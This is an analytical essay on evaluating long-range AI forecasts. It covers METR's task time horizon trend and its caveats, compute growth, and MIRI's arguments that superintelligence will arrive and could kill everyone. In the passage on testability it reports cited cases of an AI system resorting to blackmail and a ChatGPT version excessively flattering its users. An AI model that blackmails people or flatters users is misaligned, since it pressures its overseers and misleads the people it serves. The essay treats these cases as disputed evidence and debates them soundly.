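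Stock returns may still be predictable, but a pattern that looks stronger over longer periods may add almost nothing to the short-run evidence. The same could happen with a few years of AI benchmark scores.

Some long-range economic forecasts hold up better because they are less specific. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tests simple models at horizons of up to 50 years, using ranges that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. For growth in output per person, inflation and growth in labor productivity, several models' ranges contained the outcome close to 68% of the time in the median country. But results varied considerably between countries, and 50-year forecasts are hard to test anywhere because even 150 years of records cover only three separate 50-year periods.

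### Early predictions about AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. AI systems have begun to do this regularly only in the last few years.

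Simon got the date wrong, and anyone who relied on it to plan a career or a pension would have been badly misled. His admirers can reply that he was right about what AI would do and wrong only about when. They have a point about the theorem prediction, since AI did eventually do what he expected. But people could say the same of almost any failed prediction that might still come true, so the reply can't show that the forecaster had good reasons.

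For a broader study, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found an error in that comparison, and the groups looked less alike after she corrected it.

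Forecasts may cluster around twenty years because people choose a date close enough to be interesting and far enough away that nobody will hold them to it. But each failed date is not separate evidence that the next one will fail. Someone who had said "in twenty years" every year from 1965 to 2005 would have been wrong 41 times, all because human-level AI had not arrived by 2025. If human-level AI ever arrives, someone who keeps repeating that forecast will eventually be right without having learned anything about when it would happen.

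The dates in newer forecasts are mostly still in the future, but some have already moved a long way. Sarma and colleagues point out that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so a change of view was reasonable, but shifts this large add to doubts about how firm such dates are.

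The roboticist Rodney Brooks has started the kind of record that earlier forecasters failed to keep. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel that extend to 2050. In *predictions scorecard*, Brooks (2019) promises to try to score them every year and to leave the original text unedited. The record covers only one person's predictions, but readers will be able to tell if he leaves any out of the scoring.

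### What so few cases can establish

The climate projections show that forecasts can succeed decades ahead in a system that is unpredictable over weeks, and Simon's prediction shows that a leading expert can be wrong about the long-term future of his own field. One example is enough to establish each of these points, but estimating how often long-range forecasts succeed takes many independent cases, and there are far fewer of those than there are forecasts. All 17 climate projections concern one planet over overlapping decades, and most rely on similar physics.

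If each subject counts as one case, with climate, nuclear weapons and military technology as successes and borders and early AI dates as failures, then forecasts succeeded in three cases out of five. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even that range is too narrow, because researchers picked subjects they could score instead of sampling at random, and the verdicts are debatable. For instance, experts had no advantage in forecasting borders, but the forecasts still beat a forecast of no change.

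To get better evidence, Tetlock and colleagues propose that people who doubt long-range forecasting and people who believe in it take turns choosing questions, so that neither side can fill the test with easy or impossible ones. Both sides would also say beforehand how likely they thought each result was. If believers gave a 50% chance to a large expert advantage beyond 25 years and doubters gave 10%, finding one would be five times as likely on the believers' view as on the doubters'. The drawback is that nobody would know the result for 25 years.

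Until then, the reasons for past successes are more useful than the success rate. Climate modelers knew what carbon dioxide does to temperature. Nuclear specialists knew which countries had weapons programs and felt threatened. Forecasters of computing in 1967 had a trend in cost and capability that continued for decades. A confident long-range forecast about AI needs a similar cause or trend, and a reason to expect it to hold for the whole period of the forecast.

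## Testing a trend offered as support for a long-term forecast

Yudkowsky distrusted most forecasts based on graphs, but in 2021 he allowed a rare exception. He thought people could sometimes predict a surprising event if a graph had been steady, they knew what a threshold on it corresponded to, and the threshold was not far off compared with the length of the graph so far.

His exception contains three tests, and a long-term AI forecast needs three more. The trend's causes must be able to continue for as long as the forecast requires. The trend should already have survived changes in how people build the technology and how they measure it. The measure must also keep tracking the ability of interest when people optimize for it. For example, history exam results stop tracking knowledge of history if teachers coach pupils on the exact questions.

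### How METR measures the task time horizon

METR's task time horizon is a good trend to test because many forecasts depend on it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) admit its flaws but consider it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one automatically. METR pays skilled people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

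chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% task time horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *h* was 12 hours in March 2026 and *b* was about 0.6, so the 80% task time horizon was only about 70 minutes. Both figures measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the system works on its own, and AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than people do.

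METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had successfully timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. With so few long tasks, the best systems are hard to measure. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. When METR added the preview of Mythos in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

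METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and used much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks AI could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months.

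### Steady growth at a changing rate

The task time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the estimated rate depends on which years and which version of the tasks a forecaster uses. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 12 hours to a working year (about 2,000 hours) at the version 1.1 rate.

| Systems included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | From 12 to 2,000 hours |
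|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 4.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.6 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.8 years |

Even short-term forecasts depend on which years are used to fit the trend. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% task time horizon of about 5.3 hours. Extrapolating from there to the end of 2026 gives about 22 hours at the growth rate since 2019, 45 at the rate since 2023, and 120 at the rate since 2024. In January, Cotra took the long-run trend, allowed for some acceleration, and gave a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March she considered this much too conservative. The working-week horizon that Faisal reports is closest to the 45-hour extrapolation, although METR measured it with new tasks.

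METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, on which doubling times keep shrinking. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to the data because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it also means the graph can't show whether a ceiling exists.

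The trend has therefore been steady enough to support a forecast of direction, such as "The task time horizon will be longer in 2028 than in 2026." It offers less support for a forecast of a date, because the estimated doubling time has varied by more than a factor of two.

### The meaning and distance of the threshold

Forecasters can use a graph to date an event only if they know which value on the graph corresponds to the event. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% task time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one. By automated coding, he means the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say he lowered the estimate because Opus 4.6 was impressive.

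Getting from 70 minutes to the old threshold of three working years takes 12.3 doublings, and getting to the new threshold of one working year takes 10.7. Kokotajlo previously assumed 5.5 months per doubling, which in a simple extrapolation gives a wait of 68 months for the old threshold and 59 for the new one. He also shortened his doubling time to four months, which reduces the wait for the new threshold to 43 months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, but it comes from a more detailed model that gives earlier dates than these calculations.

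Cutting the threshold to a third brings the forecast date forward by about nine months, and the faster growth rate brings it forward by another 16. At this growth rate, a tenfold error in the threshold changes the date by only about 13 months. It is reasonable to learn what a value means by using a system that has reached it, even though Kokotajlo's revision may look like changing the criterion after the fact.

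A more serious possibility is that no task length on the graph is long enough to show that AI can replace software engineers. Engineers also have to find out what customers want, decide which problems matter and work with code that many other people have changed. If METR's tasks leave out something essential, AI could complete year-long versions of them and companies would still need engineers, so even a precise date extrapolated from the graph wouldn't predict when AI could replace them.

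The threshold is also far beyond the end of the graph. The graph covers seven years, or about 13 doublings at one every 196 days, and Kokotajlo's new threshold was almost 11 doublings further on. It looks closer in years only if the recent faster rate continues. At such distances, error from a poorly known growth rate becomes as important as future shocks. The threshold was also more than a hundred times longer than the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably, and the version 1.1 set had no task longer than 30 hours.

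### Causes and changes of method

Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning skill that recent training hadn't focused on. That comparison is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results and could have missed a speedup.

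Part of the growth in reinforcement learning can't continue at the same rate. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training budget increases its spending on it fifty-fold without spending more in total. After that, the share can at most double. Further growth has to come from larger budgets, cheaper chips or better methods, so the trend's doubling time might return to its older, longer value.

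Other causes may take over, such as the help AI now gives with AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this help speeds up the company's progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A forecaster who expects the fast rate to last should say which of these causes will sustain it.

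The trend has held up better through changes in method. It began with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which mainly learned to continue text, and persisted through chat assistants and systems trained to reason at length. This makes it less likely that the trend depends on a single technique that could stop producing gains. But there have been only a few such changes, and the latest one altered the growth rate.

### Joining two versions of a measure

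Researchers also change how they measure. When METR replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1, its estimates for two variants of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early values and raising the recent ones makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which changes the quantity it is estimating.

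The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the oldest systems, and combined their old estimates with new ones for later systems. If the new tasks would also have lowered those three estimates, the true long-run doubling time on version 1.1 is shorter than 196 days.

Costa examined such joins in an audit of the public evidence up to August 12, 2026. Each doubling on METR's old version amounted to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, and the difference compounds over a long forecast. Ten doublings on the old version, about a thousandfold rise, become about 12 on the new one, about a 4,300-fold rise. With Costa's 95% range, the rise on the new version could be from about 1,200-fold to 15,000-fold.

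Leaving out any one of the seven systems in the comparison still gave between 1.13 and 1.28 doublings, so no single system produced the result. But Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between versions would require testing about 31 systems on both. The analysis also treats the old estimates as exact, although their ranges were wide.

The conversion between gains on two tests can also depend on the scale. Costa compared six systems' results on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a scale suited to percentages, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, a given gain on one test matched an almost equal gain on the other. On the raw percentages, the gain on MMLU-Pro was 31% larger. A forecaster who joins results from the two tests therefore has to justify the choice of scale.

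METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit. Measurements from a single source can share the same faults, so these 52 results don't count as 52 independent confirmations of a trend. The audit recommends that researchers run a common group of systems on both the old and new versions of a test, and that anyone who publishes a dated forecast state the version, the test conditions and how they joined results from different versions.

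### Replies to the statistical criticism

Most of the statistical problems affect the estimated length of tasks more than how fast that length grows. METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent 50% task time horizons by up to 35%. Excluding publicly available tasks reduced the figure for Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the system is just good at that kind of work. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

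If the task time horizon doubles every four months, a 40% reduction cancels only about three months of progress. Errors of this size matter a great deal when estimating what a system can do today, but they change a forecast for 2035 very little.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates for tasks without timings fall within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error in human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

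If METR overestimates the length of every task by the same factor, every system's result is too high by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that varies with task length would change the doubling time. For example, only the strongest engineers might have finished the hardest tasks. Their times would be shorter than a typical engineer's, so METR would be underestimating the length of the longest tasks and the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

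Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an error that does change with task length. They used results for 26 systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily at other lengths. Progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

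GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, so its successors crossed this easy stretch soon afterward, and their rise on METR's graph probably exaggerates how much they had improved. Longer tasks may include other easy or hard stretches. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential, but their result undermines the assumption that every doubling represents the same amount of progress. A forecaster needs that assumption to infer the difficulty of the next ten doublings from the last ten.

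### Whether the measure still tracks useful work

AI companies want their systems to write software and solve checkable problems, and most of METR's tasks are of that kind. Scores can rise because systems have become better at work in general, or because training has focused on work that resembles the tests. A forecast of automated research depends on how much of the rise comes from general improvement.

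METR's November update added tasks that require more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but designing good evaluations is close to what an automated AI researcher would have to do.

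*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the task lengths expected from METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR had not measured the same systems, so Naam used estimates converted from another index, which makes the exact ratios uncertain. The companies' work also differs from METR's tasks in many ways besides length.

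A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems to, because it is only about five doublings. At four months per doubling, real work would lag METR's tasks by about 20 months. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implied. If that continued, the lag would keep growing, and the date when METR's graph reached a threshold would be a poor guide to when companies could automate the work. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to establish this, but later releases of the same data could be.

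Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people use the graph online, often to imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference too. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for an employee who knows the project. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

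METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels, which suggests that the trend isn't peculiar to software. However, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded benchmarks from its main analysis if human time was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed. The similar trends therefore come from fields where the measure works reasonably well, and they are weaker evidence for a similar trend in fields where it doesn't.

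### Computing capacity and combined indexes

Measuring computing power avoids some of these problems. Researchers can count the calculations used to train a system in 2019 and in 2026 in the same units, and they don't need a new scale when the numbers get large. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train notable AI systems had been doubling about every six months.

Whether such growth can continue depends on money, chips and electricity. Suppose the computing power used per system quadruples every year while the price per unit of computing power halves. Spending then doubles every year, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 trillion in ten years. In *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI (2026) looked for obstacles to continued growth and judged that each could probably be overcome through 2030. That supports a forecast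 for the next few years much more than it supports one for 2040.

Computing power has no clear threshold for AGI, because nobody knows how much would produce it or whether any amount would be enough. Public data aren't yet sufficient to show even how computing power relates to the task time horizon. In an audit of 62 systems, Costa found estimates of training computation for 43 and version 1.1 task time horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both.

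Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on a single scale so researchers can compare systems that took different tests. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each system. When AI masters one benchmark, the others can still measure progress, and a company gains little by training for a single test. Epoch AI has used the index to identify a possible acceleration in AI progress around April 2024.

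Nguyen and Fithian point out that the drawback of combining so many tests is that the index isn't tied to anything outside them. A person can roughly imagine what it means for AI to complete a task that takes a week, but not what a ten-point rise on the index means. Forecasters who want to predict when an event will happen therefore have to find out separately which score it corresponds to. A company could still raise the index without a general improvement by training for a skill that many of the benchmarks share, such as programming.

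### Why a total can be smoother than its parts

An average can be easier to forecast than its parts because random errors partly cancel. Suppose an index averages 36 benchmarks, and the forecast for each is typically wrong by 12 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the average is 12 ÷ √36, or two points. A forecaster could then predict overall progress closely while being far off on most individual benchmarks.

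However, benchmark errors are correlated, because one new training method can raise many scores at once. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.3, the typical error for the average is 12 × √(0.3 + 0.7/36), or about 6.8 points, and adding more benchmarks could not reduce it below 6.6. Averaging reduces errors specific to one test, but not errors shared across the whole field, such as those caused by a lasting change in the rate of progress.

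A total or average can also rise steadily when its parts change abruptly. Suppose there are ten benchmarks of increasing difficulty, and each year AI goes from 0 to 100% on one of them. The score on each benchmark jumps once and is otherwise flat, while the average rises by ten points every year.

The task time horizon summarizes tasks in much the same way. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster could have predicted a success rate of about half for such tasks without knowing which ones GPT-5 would complete.

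Someone can have good reason to be less sure about next year's AI milestones than about the general course of AI. A milestone is often a single task, such as winning a particular contest, while the long-term claim may be about the average of many tasks, which can rise more smoothly. This reasoning doesn't support confidence in a long-term claim about a single event, and an average that rose smoothly in the past won't necessarily keep rising.

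### Training loss and task scores

The best-known smooth trend in AI is the fall in training loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a regular curve as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power. For example, if loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is computing power, a tenfold increase in C lowers loss by about 11%.

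A regular trend doesn't carry over directly to individual tasks. Suppose a system must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it completes each step correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finishes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61%. Anyone who scores only the finished task would see steady improvement on the steps as a sudden leap.

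All-or-nothing scoring also makes the score hard to predict while it is rising sharply. On a 50-step task, a forecaster who expects 98% accuracy per step when the true figure will be 99% will predict a 36% success rate instead of 61%. Scoring the steps separately, or giving partial credit, shows progress earlier, but forecasters still have to know how many steps a useful task requires.

Loss curves also describe particular methods. During the 2021 exchange, a commenter argued that an older kind of neural network had improved little beyond about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that progress in language models would have stalled without a newer design called the transformer. Christiano replied that researchers might have found something else. If the commenter was right, someone extrapolating the older networks' loss would have forecast stagnation just before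 rapid progress.

Recent work on predicting task scores has had some success over short periods. Epoch AI reports that its index predicts systems' scores on individual benchmarks well. That helps fill in missing results, but forecasters still have to predict the index itself. Thomas and colleagues used a system's past scores on dated programming problems to predict its score on the following month's problems. The typical error more than doubled when they used a score from twelve months earlier instead of the most recent one, even though the systems had not changed.

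### What failure on each test looks like

| Test | Signs of failure |
|---|---|
| The graph is steady | The growth rate changes greatly with the choice of starting year |
| The threshold has a known meaning | Nobody can say what AI could do at that value, or estimates of the required value differ enormously |
| The threshold is near | Reaching it takes about as many doublings as the whole record contains, or it is beyond what the measure can score |
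| The causes can continue | Growth depends on something with a limit, such as one method's share of a budget |
| The trend survives changes of method | Progress stops when one technique runs out, or the rate changes when researchers replace the tasks |
| The measure survives optimization | Scores rise much faster than performance on real work that developers did not train for |

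## Judging long-term forecasts that rest on no trend

Some of the most confident long-term forecasts about AI don't extrapolate a trend. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects AI to become smarter than people but knows of no formal method for calculating when. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, MIRI argues that scientists and engineers have historically been much better at judging whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when a breakthrough will make it available.

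Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, describe this as the difference between easy calls and hard calls in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be after ten minutes in hot water, but almost every path ends with a melted cube. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk liked this passage but objected that comparing AI to physics implies the certainty of a natural law. The ice forecast rests on a well-tested theory and many observations of melting, but nobody has watched an industry build superhuman AI, so forecasts about it need other support.

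### What supports an endpoint forecast

The commenter who defended Yudkowsky against Turner compared Yudkowsky's forecast to predicting a Moon probe from physics. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the law that the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of its mass ratio, which is its fueled mass divided by its empty mass. Reaching the Moon takes about 11 kilometers per second. Hydrogen fuel gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometers per second, so the mass ratio must be about 12, before allowing for gravity and air resistance. That is difficult but achievable, especially for a rocket that drops its empty stages.

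The rocket equation shows that a probe can reach the Moon, but not when one will, how much it will cost, or why anyone would pay for it. The Soviet Union hit the Moon in 1959 with a rocket developed from a nuclear missile, which nobody could have predicted from the equation. Nobody has traveled to Mars, although the same physics allows it.

Leo Szilard could also rely on experiments when he warned the US government about atomic weapons in 1939. Earlier that year, he and Walter Zinn had found that uranium releases extra neutrons when it splits, which a chain reaction requires. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on their book's website, that Szilard still could not have predicted that the first weapon would be ready to test in six years. The date depended on a wartime project costing about $2 billion, which his warning helped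 to start. Fermi's doubts in 1939 show that the possibility of atomic weapons was not obvious to everyone.

The chess example comes from *Belief in Intelligence*, in which Yudkowsky imagines watching Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't guess Kasparov's next move, but he can predict that Kasparov will win, because he knows Kasparov's goal and how good he is at reaching it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same idea to chess programs. As we become more confident of a program's strength, we grow surer of the outcome and less sure of the next move.

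One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that a thermostat works the same way. If it is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. A system that keeps correcting for disturbances can reach its goal by many routes. But it has to be strong enough to overcome them, and a thermostat can't keep a room warm if the boiler breaks.

We can measure chess players' strength from their long record of games. Under the standard Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game on average, counting a draw as half a point. A 400-point advantage gives 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99. Nobody can calculate a similar rating for the AI industry against the problem of building superhuman AI.

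| Support | Example | What it justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical law | Moon probe | The thing is possible | Date, cost, whether anyone does it |
| A demonstration of a key step | Szilard's warning | The thing is probably possible, and more work should bring it closer | Date, cost, whether anyone pays for the work |
| A persistent push toward a goal | Kasparov's win | The outcome, if the push is strong enough and continues | The route, and often the date |

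### The premises behind superhuman AI

The claim that AI will eventually exceed people at nearly all tasks draws on all of these kinds of support. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) sets out much of the reasoning step by step. With MIRI's points about developers added, the argument has six premises:

1. Human brains show that human-level ability is physically possible.
2. Brains are well short of the physical limits.
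3. People can build machines with greater ability at a price someone could pay.
4. Developers will have strong reasons to build them and will keep trying.
5. If current methods fall short, developers will find others that work.
6. Nothing will stop them permanently.

The first premise is an observation, but no single brain can prove it, because none can do every job as well as the best person at that job. AI Impacts therefore treats humanity as a whole as the proof, since people together can do any task that the best human can, and each task takes only one person's labor.

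Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* by comparing the speeds of transistors and neurons. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Speed doesn't guarantee better ideas, but games provide separate evidence. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note that within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Other tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, leave no room for improvement because people already do them perfectly.

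The third premise is partly a forecast about engineering. AI Impacts points out that some physically possible things are probably beyond anyone's ability to make. For example, perhaps nobody will ever be able to recreate the exact arrangement that the water in Niagara Falls had ten minutes ago. AI developers don't have to copy anything so precisely, and existing systems already do many things that people do. The evidence from these systems is much stronger now than it was in 2022, but it doesn't show that AI can do all the remaining tasks.

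The last three premises are forecasts about people. AI Impacts calls the step about incentives "relatively uncertain", because social or legal penalties could cancel out the profits. MIRI expects companies to work harder on other algorithms if today's methods stall, and Yudkowsky guesses that they need between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer. Several routes make the forecast more likely to hold, but less so if one obstacle, such as a shortage of money, could block them all.

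Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to make the sixth premise false, at least for a few decades, by campaigning for a treaty to halt the research. As Adler explains in a review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its main claim is about what would happen if someone built superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when or how anyone will build it.

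If a forecaster gives each of premises 3 to 6 a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is only 81%. The forecaster can therefore be nearly certain that brains exist without being nearly certain of the conclusion.

The claim that everyone will die needs further premises. Adler lists three: that superintelligence will have goals its makers did not intend, that it can best achieve those goals without thriving humans, and that it will be able to kill everyone. The existence of brains does not directly support the first two. Quirk, for example, agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and could defeat us, but is less convinced that they certainly would.

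Dates also need their own support. MIRI would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. It describes this as a guess based on the large improvements of recent years. Such estimates can change quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares note that between 2021 and 2023, the Metaculus community's date for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2033.

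### Examples chosen from successes

According to Lawfare's summary, one of the book's arguments is that airplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets once seemed unattainable but physics permitted them, and there is no reason superintelligence would be different. All three technologies were eventually built, so to learn how often this reasoning works, we also need to know about technologies that physics permitted but that failed or were never built.

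In the 1960s, the future of supersonic passenger travel seemed easy to predict. Military jets had already flown faster than sound, and governments and aircraft makers expected airlines to follow. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, but only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. The forecasters were right that supersonic passenger travel was possible, but high fuel costs and sonic booms kept the market too small for it to become normal.

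Fusion power is a closer parallel to AI. The Sun proves that fusion can release energy, much as brains prove that intelligence is possible, and governments have funded fusion research since the 1950s. Yet MIRI itself notes that fusion power has been "twenty years away" for the past fifty years.

MIRI can reply that commercial fusion may still arrive and that the endpoint argument never included a date. But the argument is less useful without a date. Even if fusion power does arrive eventually, believing that in 1975 would not have helped anyone decide how to generate electricity over the next fifty years.

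A better reply is that AI companies can sell each improvement along the way. An AI system that can do half of a programmer's work may earn a great deal, which gives developers more money to keep trying, while a fusion reactor that almost produces more power than it uses earns nothing from electricity customers. This is a good reason to expect AI companies to be more persistent than fusion researchers, though it assumes that customers will keep paying enough to cover the rising cost of development.

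Critics of skeptics also choose their examples selectively. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a *New York Times* article, published about two months before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, suggesting that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. One absurd forecast doesn't show that skeptics are usually wrong.

A list of forecasts written before anyone knew the results is more informative. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they expected by 2000, the same list Albright used to compare computing with other fields. Open Philanthropy reports that assessors judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The assessors agreed most about clear forecasts, such as direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

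The 45% figure shows how different the record looks when someone counts the misses, but it isn't a success rate for endpoint arguments. Some of the missing innovations may have arrived after 2000, and others may never have had strong support. A fairer test of the argument from brains would list things that already existed in nature and that people then tried hard to build. The list would include flight, which birds showed was possible and people achieved, and fusion, which powers the Sun but is not yet a commercial source of power.

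### Whether the claim can be tested

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise a different objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI and no testable ones about earlier systems. They dispute that AI built with today's methods will have alien motives and kill everyone, but not that AI could surpass people.

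Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing systems, including one that resorted to blackmail and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail and flatter, so these cases fit a theory of human-like motives better. Each side can explain the same behavior after it happens, so to learn more from the next such case, both would have to say beforehand what they expect and what would count against their view.

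Some defenders of Yudkowsky reply that optimists lack distinctive predictions too. If a pessimist and an optimist both expect AI to keep improving until it is superhuman, and disagree only about what happens afterward, the optimist's view is just as untested as the pessimist's. This is correct, but it is a reason for both to be less confident, unless they have other evidence.

The claim about ability is easier to test, because some of its premises should have visible consequences before the endpoint. If brains are far from the physical limits, AI should go on to pass the best people in one field after another. If AI instead stalled just below the best human level in many fields for decades, despite heavy investment, that would count against this premise. The premise that developers will keep trying would be in doubt if they abandoned the goal after a long slowdown.

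A deadline also makes the claim testable. MIRI said it would be surprised by a wait of more than twenty years. Readers can check this in the mid-2040s, although it would be easier to score if MIRI had given a probability.

### Betting against a set of predictions

Yudkowsky's offer to bet against a whole list of Christiano's predictions could work as follows. Suppose Christiano makes 20 independent predictions and gives each a 90% chance of coming true. He should then expect five or more misses with a probability of about 4%. If Yudkowsky gives each prediction only a 75% chance, he should put that probability at 59%. Yudkowsky could bet $25 against Christiano's $75 that at least five predictions will miss, and each would expect to profit.

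Predictions about AI are rarely independent, however. Suppose a new training method has a one-in-ten chance of disrupting the whole field, and each prediction has a 55% chance of failing if that happens and a 5% chance otherwise. Each prediction still has a 90% chance of coming true overall, but the chance of five or more misses is 10%, compared with 4% if the predictions were independent. Christiano could therefore be perfectly calibrated on each item and still lose more than twice as often as the simple calculation implies. Before betting, the two would have to agree on how to allow for this correlation.

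Turner's complaint that only Christiano would be making predictions would be much weaker if both men stated the chance of five or more misses, because Yudkowsky would then also have made a forecast that could count against him. If five or more happened, Yudkowsky's 59% would get a Brier score of 0.17 and Christiano's 4% would get 0.92, where lower is better. If fewer happened, the scores would be 0.35 and 0.002.

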